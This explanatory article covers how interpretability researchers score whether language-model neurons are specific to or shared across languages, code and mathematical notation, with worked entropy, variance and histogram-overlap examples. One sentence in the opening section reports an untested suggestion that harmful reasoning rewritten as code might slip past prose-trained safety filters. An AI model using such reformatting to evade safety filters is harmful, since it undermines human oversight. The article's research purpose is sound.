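# How format-specific or format-agnostic individual neurons in language models are

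## What is a neuron, and what would make it format-specific?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Inside the network, the text exists only as numbers, and researchers often study these numbers one by one, as the activity of single neurons. A neuron is format-specific if it is active almost only on one form of text, such as Hindi or Python, and format-agnostic if it is about equally active on every form. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) drew this kind of distinction for natural languages, and *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) extended it to program code and mathematical notation.

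Take modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Yuan and Su include it in a test set that expresses 18 reasoning concepts in six surface forms each. In English it becomes a small argument about the weather: if it rains the ground is wet, it rains, so the ground is wet. In Python it is a function of two lines:

```
def modus_ponens(p, q):
    return q if p else None
```

In logical notation it is a single line, $P \to Q,\ P \vdash Q$. A logician would see one inference here. The model receives three strings that have almost nothing in common on the surface. If anything inside it is the same in all three cases, that could be a single neuron, or some pattern across thousands of them. (The match is also looser than it looks. The English version is about rain, the logic line is about nothing in particular, and the function leaves the conditional premise implicit in its control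 flow. Any test of "the same content" inherits that slack from its examples.)

Format-specificity matters in practice because a finding about a neuron in one format may not hold in another. Suppose a researcher studies a model on English prose, finds a neuron that is active whenever the model draws a certain kind of inference, and builds a monitor on it. The monitor will work on Python only if the neuron behaves the same way there. Yuan and Su observe that most alignment work and adversarial testing uses English prose, and they suggest that harmful reasoning rewritten as code might slip past safety filters trained on prose, though they did not test any filter.

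### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table that it learned in training. The vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Llama-2-13B, two of the openly available models that *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) covers.

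The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, which is how the vector at "wet" can come to carry something about "rains". The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block) works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something to add to it, so the vector after layer $\ell$ is the original one plus every contribution so far:

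$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (The formula omits some rescaling that real models apply.) In their survey of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a shared channel and say that attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using these probabilities.

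### Inside the MLP block

The MLP block takes the residual-stream vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix that makes it wider, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each element, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to the original width:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

A neuron is one element of the wide vector in the middle, taken after the nonlinearity. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, split the output of the block into one term per neuron, which makes it easier to see what each one contributes:

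$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is a column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $v_i$ is a row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. The neuron's input pattern is $k_i$, and the activation $a_i$ is larger the better $x$ matches it. The neuron adds $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to $a_i$. This interpretation goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats $k_i$ as the key and $v_i$ as the value of a memory cell. It conjectures that the key captures a pattern in the preceding text and the value represents the tokens likely to come next.

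A neuron could therefore be format-specific in its input or its output. Its input pattern might occur only in Python, or its output vector might favour Python tokens regardless of what activated it. Statistics about when a neuron is active are evidence only about its input.

Many recent models use a gated version of the block, with a third matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \left(\sigma(xW_{\mathrm{gate}}) \odot xW_{\mathrm{in}}\right)W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

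The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. In SwiGLU, the example used in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), $\sigma$ is a function that stays near zero for most negative inputs and approaches the input itself for large positive ones. A gated neuron has two input patterns, and its activation is the product of a gate value and an input value. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron whose gate matches "a verb comes next" and whose input and output vectors both correspond to the word "review". When a verb comes next, the neuron adds more of "review" if the residual stream already points towards it, and pushes the stream further away if it points away.

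This complicates the question of when a neuron is active. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its value after $\sigma$ exceeds zero, which in a gated model is the gate value alone, before the multiplication. If $x$ matches the gate pattern with a score of 2 and the input pattern with a score of −3, the gate value is about 1.8 and the full activation is about −5.3. The neuron counts as active even though it is subtracting its output vector. Their activation probability, the share of tokens in a given language on which a neuron is above zero, therefore measures only the gate in Llama models but the whole activation in models with the plain MLP.

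### Neurons and coordinates

Published studies use the word "neuron" for different things. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) apply it to any single output dimension of any component, so a layer of BERT, an early transformer model, has 768 neurons and one attention head has 64. Yuan and Su use it for elements of the residual stream, which they extract as the hidden state at each layer. Tang and colleagues use it for elements of the wide vector inside the MLP block. An element of the residual stream is better called a residual-stream coordinate; *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* calls it a "dimension" and contrasts it with MLP neurons. A more general word is "unit", which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses for neurons, directions that combine many neurons, and learned features.

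Neurons are different from the coordinates of the residual stream. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B, or 11,000 in each of its 32 layers, while the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. Each neuron has its own input pattern and output vector, which a coordinate lacks. A coordinate's value is a sum to which every attention head and every neuron in the layers so far may have contributed.

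Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how much the choice of unit can matter. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for small sets of units that account for how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when they searched among MLP neurons than when they searched among the elements of the MLP's output, the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. They suspect this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more meaningful units than individual output elements.

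For this reason, papers that make claims about "neurons" may not be describing the same objects. Yuan and Su report that format-agnostic neurons are most common in the middle layers, and note that this mirrors what Tang and colleagues found for languages. However, Yuan and Su studied coordinates and Tang and colleagues studied MLP neurons, so the resemblance is suggestive but is not a replication.

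### Specific, agnostic, invariant

Suppose a researcher gives a model two pieces of content, modus ponens and set intersection, each written in English, Python and notation, and records the activations of three neurons. The activation values in this example are invented.

| | English, modus ponens | English, intersection | Python, modus ponens | Python, intersection | Notation, modus ponens | Notation, intersection |
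|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Neuron A is format-specific. It is active on Python regardless of content, perhaps because its input pattern matches the keyword that opens a function. Neurons B and C are both format-agnostic, since each averages 3 in every form, and any score based on averages within each form will rate them equal. But neuron B responds to modus ponens in English and in notation, and to set intersection in Python. Only neuron C is form-invariant, meaning that it responds in the same way to the same content in every form.

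A form-invariant neuron is also format-agnostic, provided the forms carry the same contents. But a format-agnostic neuron isn't always form-invariant, as neuron B shows, and neurons like B may not be rare. According to Barez and colleagues, individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron that responded to a different concept in each form could easily be classified as format-agnostic.

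A neuron with an activation of 3 on every input trivially meets the definition of form-invariance, but it carries no information about content. Naganna and colleagues mean something more demanding when they ask whether arithmetic neurons are form-invariant. They mean neurons that help compute a particular sum and do the same job whether the sum is written as symbols, a word problem or Python code.

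Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts. By that definition, a neuron that represents modus ponens would have to behave like neuron C. They would also require that changing the neuron's activation shifts the model's output towards or away from the concept, which a table of activations cannot show.

### The tools

Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread over a set of categories. Across six forms, a neuron's entropy ranges from zero, when all its activity falls in one form, to the natural logarithm of 6 (about 1.79), when its activity is spread equally. Low entropy marks a format-specific neuron and high entropy a format-agnostic one. Studies differ in whether entropy is calculated from how often the neuron activates on each form or from the average size of its activation.

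Ablation means setting chosen activations to zero, or to their average over some body of text, to see what the model loses. Zeroing is simpler, but Arora and colleagues caution that it may produce activations unlike any in normal use, in which case some of the damage could come from the intervention itself. Sajjad and colleagues point out that testing every possible combination of neurons would take too much computation, so researchers usually first rank neurons by a score that is easier to compute, then ablate the top-ranked ones.

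Researchers often measure the damage from ablation with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text more poorly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If ablating some neurons raises perplexity on French but not on Vietnamese, the model was relying on those neurons for French in particular.

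Activation patching replaces activations instead of removing them. The researcher stores activations from one run of the model and writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with two prompts, one about the location of the Eiffel Tower, which leads to "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which leads to "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries enough of the difference between the prompts to shift the answer. The same procedure works across forms, for example by copying activations from an English run into a Python run.

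A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To test whether a model encodes a property similarly across formats, researchers can train the probe on activations from English and test it on activations from Python. If the probe succeeds, the property sits in a similar place in both. The model may still not use the property, and a flexible enough probe can also memorise its training examples, as Sajjad and colleagues discuss.

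A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that represents a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero on any given token. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set usually has 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, or about 65,000 to 524,000 features for a 4,096-dimensional vector. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing, whereas a neuron stands for several.

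Jaccard overlap compares two sets, such as the neurons most important for a task in prose and those most important for it in code. It is the number of neurons the sets share, divided by the number that appear in either set. Two sets of 100 neurons with 50 in common have an overlap of 50 out of 150, or one third. That is far above chance, since two sets of 100 drawn at random from a layer of 11,000 neurons would share about one neuron.

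## How is format specificity turned into a number?

An entropy score starts from one number per form, such as the share of French tokens on which a neuron is active. The first such score for language models was language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced to find neurons specific to one natural language. *MMNeuron* (2024) later applied the same formula to subject domains in models that take both images and text, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied it to programming languages.

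### Counting activations

Tang and colleagues took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They ran the text through base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, so that such training would not affect the results. For every neuron, with activation $a$, they recorded the activation probability in each language $k$:

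$$p_k = \Pr(a > 0 \mid \text{language } k)$$

The seven probabilities need not sum to one, because a neuron can be active on most tokens in several languages. Dividing each by their total gives shares that do, and LAPE is the entropy of these shares:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{m} p_m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 55% of Japanese tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other five languages. These probabilities add up to 1.25.

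| Language | Probability | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.352 |
| Japanese | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.361 |
| Each of the other five | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.066 |

The contributions add up to about 1.04. The maximum for seven languages is $\ln 7$, or about 1.95, so the example neuron is well towards the specific end.

The division removes information about how active the neuron is overall. If every probability in the example were a hundred times smaller, the shares would be the same and LAPE would still be 1.04, even though the neuron would be active on fewer than one Chinese token in a hundred. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a minimum activation probability in at least one language.

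A neuron's LAPE score also depends on which languages are tested. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their method can't be used to classify neurons when there is only one language. If the example neuron had been tested only on Chinese and Japanese, it would have scored 0.692 out of a possible 0.693 and looked almost perfectly agnostic.

### Which activation to count

In a gated model, LAPE uses only the gate value to determine whether a neuron is active. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni et al., 2025) points out that SiLU, the nonlinearity in SwiGLU blocks, always has the same sign as its input. So a neuron counts as active whenever the dot product of the residual-stream vector $x$ and the gate pattern is positive, however small.

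*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives a practical reason for using only the gate value and leaving out the other factor in the product. Across neurons and languages, gate values are positive about 25% of the time, and the rate differs about threefold between the most and least active languages. The full product is positive about 50% of the time in every language, so the languages' shares come out almost equal and the entropy is close to its maximum whatever the neuron does.

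The 50% figure would follow if the second factor were positive on about half of all tokens, independently of the gate. The product is positive when both factors have the same sign, which would then happen about half the time, whether the gate is positive on 5% of tokens or 60%.

The same study tested how this choice affects which neurons LAPE selects in Llama-3.1-8B. It replaced the selected neurons' gate values with averages from other languages, then divided the damage to the intended language by the damage to other languages. The ratio was 22.8 when LAPE counted gate values and 4.5 when it counted products, so counting gate values is a better way to find language-specific neurons with LAPE.

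### Entropy as an effective number

An entropy of 1.04 is hard to picture, but its exponential is easier. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of how to measure diversity, recommends the exponential to ecologists, who have long used entropy to describe how evenly a community is divided among species. If $n$ species are equally common, the entropy is $\ln n$ and its exponential is $n$. An uneven community gets the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. (The step from average log probability to perplexity is the same one.)

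For the example neuron, $e^{1.04}$ is about 2.8, so its activity is as spread out as that of a neuron equally active in 2.8 languages and silent in the rest. The five weak languages hold only 8% of the total share but contribute 0.33 of the entropy of 1.04. If the neuron were silent in those five, the effective number of languages would fall to 2.0. Entropy is quite sensitive to low levels of background activity, particularly when many categories have some.

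The effective number also doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. The example neuron's entropy is 1.04 with natural logarithms and 1.51 with base 2, but both convert to 2.8 languages. The effective number does depend on how many languages were tested, so 2.8 out of seven means something very different from 2.8 out of three.

### Averaging activations instead

Counting treats an activation of 0.01 and an activation of 10 as the same event. Tang and colleagues also tried a variant that takes size into account, language activation value entropy (LAVE). It replaces the activation probability with the mean activation $\bar a_k$ in each language:

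$$v'_k = \frac{\bar a_k}{\sum_m \bar a_m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAVE} = -\sum_k v'_k \ln v'_k$$

The same neuron can count as language-specific under one of LAPE and LAVE and language-agnostic under the other. The two invented neurons below show this for a case with only two languages, where a neuron's activation is exactly zero on every token where it is inactive.

| Neuron | Language | Share of tokens active | Activation when active | Mean over all tokens |
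|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | French | 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 |
| D | English | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| E | French | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| E | English | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1 |

LAPE gives neuron D an effective number of 2.0 languages, the maximum, and neuron E 1.2. LAVE gives D 1.2 and E 2.0. Both scores are correct, because D is active equally often in both languages but much more strongly in French, while E is active often but weakly in French and rarely but strongly in English.

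In a plain MLP, a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so the mean measures that contribution better than a count does. But a few very large activations can dominate a mean, and a researcher may not want to classify a neuron as French because of an extreme response to one French word. Counting worked better in Tang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B. Ablating the neurons LAVE picked for Indonesian also damaged the model's predictions in Spanish, whereas the damage from ablating LAPE's neurons was mostly confined to the intended language. The comparison used only one model and took gate values as the activations, so it doesn't show that counting is better in general.

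A neuron's average activation can also be negative, because SiLU returns small negative values, down to about −0.28, for negative inputs. This can happen when the neuron's gate is closed on most tokens. Entropy is undefined for negative shares, so any score based on averages needs a rule for handling them.

### Format entropy

Yuan and Su face this problem in a stronger form, because they study residual-stream coordinates. A coordinate can be large and positive on one input and large and negative on another, and its zero point does not separate "on" from "off" in the way that it roughly does for a neuron. They therefore use the size of the activation and disregard its sign. For each coordinate, they compute an average size for each of six forms, scale the six averages to sum to one, and take the entropy:

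$$H = -\sum_{f=1}^{6} p_f \ln p_f, \qquad p_f = \frac{|\bar a_f|}{\sum_{g} |\bar a_g|}$$

The six forms are English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured step-by-step data. Suppose a coordinate has an average size of 2.0 on code and 0.1 on each of the other five. The total is 2.5, so code has a share of 0.8 and the others have 0.04 each. Code contributes 0.179 to the entropy and each other form contributes 0.129, so the format entropy is about 0.82. The maximum for six forms is 1.79. The effective number of forms is about 2.3, even though the response to code is twenty times as large as any other.

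The scale works differently for prose and code because three of the six forms are prose. A coordinate that responded only to Python would score zero. One that responded equally to all three kinds of prose, and to nothing else, would score $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, with an effective number of 3. Both are specific to one kind of writing in the everyday sense, but the second counts as much less specific on this scale.

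The averages also use far less data than LAPE's probabilities. Yuan and Su have 54 texts in each form and record the activation only at each text's last token, so every average is over 54 numbers. They chose the last token, as is standard, because the model has had access to the whole text by then. But the last token also differs systematically between forms. In their modus ponens example, the English and French versions end with a full stop, the Python function ends with `None`, and the notation ends with $Q$. A coordinate that responded strongly to full stops could look specific to prose.

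Some evidence suggests that last-token activations can be misleading in this way. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on multiple-choice questions from different subjects, in which the last-token representations grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give, not by the question's content. The study then left out the answer choices and averaged over all token positions.

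### Mean absolute value or absolute mean?

Yuan and Su describe their score in words as based on the "mean absolute activation per form". That means removing the signs first and averaging afterwards. In their formula, the bar for the mean is inside the absolute value, so the averaging comes first:

$$\text{in words: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i| \qquad\qquad \text{in the formula: } \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\right|$$

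The two are equal when all the activations have the same sign. For activations of +1 and −1, the first is 1 and the second is 0.

This can reverse the conclusion about a coordinate. If the coordinate in the example above is +2 on half of the code texts, −2 on the other half, and 0.1 on every text in the other forms, the version in words still gives an average of 2.0 for code and a format entropy of 0.82. The version in the formula gives code an average of zero. The five remaining forms then have equal shares, so the format entropy is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, and the effective number is 5. The coordinate now looks largely format-agnostic because its strongest form no longer contributes to the score.

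Using plain means can also make a coordinate look format-specific when it isn't. Suppose a coordinate swings between +2 and −2 in all six forms. Its mean absolute activation is 2 in every form, so its format entropy is at the maximum. Its plain mean is close to zero in every form, but with 54 texts it will rarely be exactly zero. Applied to these plain means, the formula would calculate shares from six small values that are mostly sampling noise, and might report a preference for whichever form happened to have the largest.

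The difference could matter for Yuan and Su's counts of format-agnostic units because residual-stream coordinates can be positive or negative. Their appendix includes some of their code but not the entropy calculation, so it is unclear which version they ran. *Decodable But Not Detachable* avoids this ambiguity because its formula takes the absolute value at each token and then averages over tokens and texts.

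### Scores that do not rely on entropy alone

Entropy measures how concentrated a neuron's activity is, regardless of which language it is concentrated in. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) instead measure how well each neuron detects a particular language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text. To score a neuron for French, they ranked all 3,000 texts by this average and computed the average precision, which is high when the French texts are near the top.

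For example, suppose there are three French texts, and the neuron ranks them first, second and fourth. The share of texts so far that are French is 1/1 at the first French text, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The average precision is the mean of these shares, about 0.92. A perfect detector scores 1, and a neuron that ranked the 3,000 texts at random would score about 1/6.

Average precision depends only on how a neuron's activation ranks the texts. A neuron with an activation of 5.0 on every French text and 4.9 on every other text gets a perfect score for French, but LAPE would class it as fully agnostic because its activation is always above zero. Kojima and colleagues also keep the neurons with the lowest scores, reasoning that a neuron whose activation is reliably lower on French than on anything else carries information about French too. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025)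 replaces average precision with a correlation ratio, which measures both kinds of association with a single value.

(Kojima and colleagues cast a wider net than Tang and colleagues. They count about 1.36 million neurons in Llama-2-7B, or 42,496 per layer, which matches the combined outputs of all the attention and MLP weight matrices. Most of these are not neurons in the sense of elements of the MLP's wide vector.)

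Other scores keep the activation probabilities but combine them differently. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability from its entropy:

$$\text{score} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k \;-\; \lambda \max_k p_k$$

Low scores again mark the neurons of interest. The second term accounts for how active a neuron is overall, which LAPE does not. With $\lambda = 1$, the Chinese–Japanese neuron from the first example scores $1.04 - 0.60 = 0.44$, while the version that is a hundred times less active stays at about 1.04. The researchers set $\lambda$ to avoid mistakenly selecting neurons that are active in every language. They then count the languages in which each selected neuron is highly active, and call the neuron "language-specific" only if there is exactly one. The Chinese–Japanese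 neuron would be "language-related" in their scheme, whereas Tang and colleagues allow a neuron to be specific to two languages. The researchers also computed the probabilities on answers to maths problems in ten languages instead of on Wikipedia, so the choice of text could explain some of the difference between their neurons and Tang and colleagues'.

Zhao and colleagues, who look for neurons sensitive to particular cultures, subtract a neuron's second-highest activation probability from its highest. In their ablation tests, this margin identified such neurons better than entropy did. The margin is small for any neuron that responds about equally to two languages, such as the Chinese–Japanese neuron, whose margin is only 0.05. A neuron that was active on 90% of Chinese tokens and 80% of tokens in the six other languages would have a margin of 0.10, twice as large. Its entropy would still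 be almost exactly the maximum, because entropy is low only when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or a few languages.

All of these scores describe when a neuron is active, which may differ from when it affects the model's predictions. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) tries to measure both with a score for programming languages that combines how strongly a neuron activates with the gradient of the loss. The gradient measures how much the model's prediction error would change if the activation changed slightly. A neuron that is very active on Python but has no effect on the model's predictions of Python code would have a gradient near zero.

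Entropy can also be taken over something much finer than languages or formats. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, calculate it over the 32,000 tokens of a model's vocabulary, using the average activation on each token. The maximum is $\ln 32{,}000$, or about 10.4. They compared ordinary models with models that they had trained to keep only the 64 largest activations in most layers. Token entropy in the early layers of the ordinary models was about 9.3 to 9.5, an effective number of 11,000 to 13,000 tokens. In the sparse models it was 6 to 7, or about 400 to 1,100 tokens. (Their units are elements of the hidden state, so these are results about coordinates.)

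Their formula, like Yuan and Su's, does not quite match its description. It divides the total activation on each token by the length of the whole corpus, but to give the average response to that token, it would have to divide by the number of times the token occurs. Taken literally, the formula would give tokens larger shares simply for being common.

A coordinate can have low token entropy without having low format entropy. One that responded only to the Python keyword `def` would score low on both, but one that responded only to digits would have low token entropy and could still be format-agnostic, because digits appear in prose, code and mathematical notation.

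## What does an entropy score miss?

An entropy score reduces a neuron's behaviour to one number per form, so neurons that behave very differently can get the same score. Averaging over texts hides which content a neuron responded to. Counting activations above zero also hides how strongly it responded, and treats all negative activations as inactivity.

### High entropy without content

Suppose that two concepts, A and B, each appear in prose, code and mathematical notation, and that three invented neurons respond as follows.

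| | A, prose | A, code | A, maths | B, prose | B, code | B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three neurons average 1 in every form, so each form has a share of one third and the entropy is $\ln 3$ (about 1.10), the maximum for three forms. LAPE cannot separate them either, because each neuron is active equally often in every form (neuron 1 on all texts, neurons 2 and 3 on half). Yet only neuron 2 is form-invariant in a useful sense. Neuron 1 carries no information about content, and neuron 3, like neuron B in the earlier example, switches its preference in code.

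Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, can tell the three apart. It writes the activation for concept $c$ in form $f$ as a sum of four parts:

$$a_{cf} = m + b_c + u_f + g_{cf}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's overall average response. The concept effect $b_c$ is the average for concept $c$ minus $m$, and the form effect $u_f$ is the average for form $f$ minus $m$. The interaction $g_{cf}$ is the remainder, which depends on the particular combination of concept and form.

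For neuron 3, concept A averages 4/3 and concept B averages 2/3, so the concept effects are +1/3 and −1/3. The form effects are all zero. For A in code, the first three parts add up to 4/3 but the activation is 0, so the interaction is −4/3. For A in prose and in maths it is +2/3, and for B the signs are reversed. Squaring each part and adding up over the six cells gives the variation due to each:

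| | Concept | Form | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.33 | 6 |

Neuron 1 has no variation to split, all of neuron 2's variation comes from the concept, and about 89% of neuron 3's comes from the interaction between concept and format. Entropy gives all three the same score because averaging over concepts cancels $b_c$ and $g_{cf}$ in the equation, and the entropy depends only on what remains, $m + u_f$.

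A high constant level $m$ can even hide a preference for one form, because it is part of every form's average. A neuron that averages 0 in prose, 3 in code and 0 in maths has an entropy of zero. If its activation were 10 higher everywhere, the averages would be 10, 13 and 10, and the entropy would be 1.09, almost the maximum. The variance split would be the same in both cases. If the neuron responded equally to the two concepts, form would account for all the variation between cells.

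Real models do have units with a high constant level. A few residual-stream values, called "massive activations", are far larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the residual-stream vectors containing them keep nearly the same size and direction across tasks and inputs. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. A coordinate with a massive activation on every input would get a near-perfect score for format-agnosticism without carrying any content. Massive activations occur at particular token positions, though, so they affect a score only if it includes those positions. Yuan and Su recorded only the last token of each text, so it is unclear how many of their format-agnostic coordinates are massive activations.

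Yuan and Su's test set would suit a variance split because it has all 18 concepts in all six forms, but the analysis would have to allow for noise. If a coordinate's 108 cell averages were only random noise, the expected split would be about 16% concept, 5% form and 79% interaction, because the interaction has 85 of the 107 degrees of freedom. A large interaction share is therefore weak evidence that a unit behaves like neuron 3, unless it exceeds the share expected from noise.

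### A variance split on real neurons

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of split to models that take speech as input in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, with emotions in place of concepts and languages in place of forms. They recorded how often each neuron's gate value was positive for five emotions in eight languages, using only recordings whose emotion the model had recognised correctly. They took the 0.5% of neurons that best distinguished emotions in the pooled data and, for each one, divided the emotion effect by the sum of the emotion effect and the interaction. On this scale, neuron 2 would score 1 and neuron 3 would score 0.11.

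The four models scored between 0.30 (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) and 0.59 (MiniCPM-o-4.5). So even among neurons chosen for responding to emotion across languages, 41% to 70% of the emotion-related variation was specific to particular languages. Noise does not explain this, since it made up an estimated 13% to 22% of the raw interaction and correcting for it changed no model's score by more than 0.03.

Recording conditions may explain some of the interaction patterns. Each language's data came from a single dataset, some with acted speech and others with more natural speech, and the patterns matched this difference at least as closely as they matched how related the languages were. A study of prose and code could have the same problem if, for example, all its code examples came from one template.

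The split also suggested a less extreme separation between languages than comparing lists of top neurons did. When Zhao, Koehn and colleagues selected emotion neurons separately in each language, the Jaccard overlap between two languages' sets was mostly below 0.10. That figure can understate how much the languages share, because a neuron can respond to anger in two languages but make the top 0.5% in only one.

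A neuron with a larger shared component doesn't necessarily matter more to the model. Averaged over the four models, the shared component was largest for neutral speech and fear, but ablation most affected anger, happiness and sadness. The researchers attribute this to how well the models recognised each emotion before ablation.

A table of averages also leaves out the variation within each cell. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) split the variation in whole representations of words, not single neurons, and found that 56% to 72% of it was specific to the word's context, while the interaction between word and word class accounted for only 2% to 8%.

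### Comparing whole distributions

The spread of a unit's activations within a category can be informative. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied residual-stream coordinates, which they call neurons, on texts with labels such as the topic of a news article. For each topic, a coordinate's values formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the coordinates that responded most strongly to a topic, the distributions for different topics had different centres and often overlapped little. They overlapped much more in coordinates that responded less strongly. Ablating a coordinate only when its value was in the range typical of one topic did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other topics than ablating it everywhere. This selective ablation relies on the activation values, which an on/off count would discard.

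Distribution-aware Language Neuron selection (DLN), a method from September 2026, brings the same idea to language-specific neurons. Its developers are the researchers who compared gate values with full products as inputs to LAPE. DLN uses gate values in the same seven languages that Tang and colleagues used, but keeps a full histogram for each neuron in each language. It then measures how similar two languages' histograms are with the overlap coefficient, which takes the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adds these up:

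$$\mathrm{OVL}(k,k') = \sum_j \min\left(q_{k,j},\, q_{k',j}\right)$$

Here $q_{k,j}$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ whose gate value falls in bin $j$. The coefficient is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no bin in common. The researchers used 400 bins, but three are enough for an invented example:

| Gate value | English | Each other language | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
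| Below 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Above 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The overlap between English and any other language is 0.35, and the overlap between any two of the others is 1.

DLN then splits the languages into two clusters so that the highest overlap between a language in one cluster and a language in the other is as low as possible. In the example, this split puts English on its own, because any other would separate two languages with identical histograms. If the split's highest overlap is below a cutoff (about 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B), DLN selects the neuron and labels it by the smaller cluster. The neuron is single-language if that cluster contains one language and multi-language if it contains two or three.

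The example neuron is therefore a single-language neuron for English. Under LAPE, its effective number of languages would be 6.6 out of seven, because it activates with probability 0.25 in English and 0.90 in each of the other six.

### How the two methods compare

The researchers tested both methods by mean-patching, which replaces gate values with averages from other languages, as in their earlier comparison of gate values with products. They measured the rise in negative log probability per token; a rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text, and "damage" means the rise in the intended language.

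| Language | LAPE neurons | Damage | DLN single-language neurons | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 |

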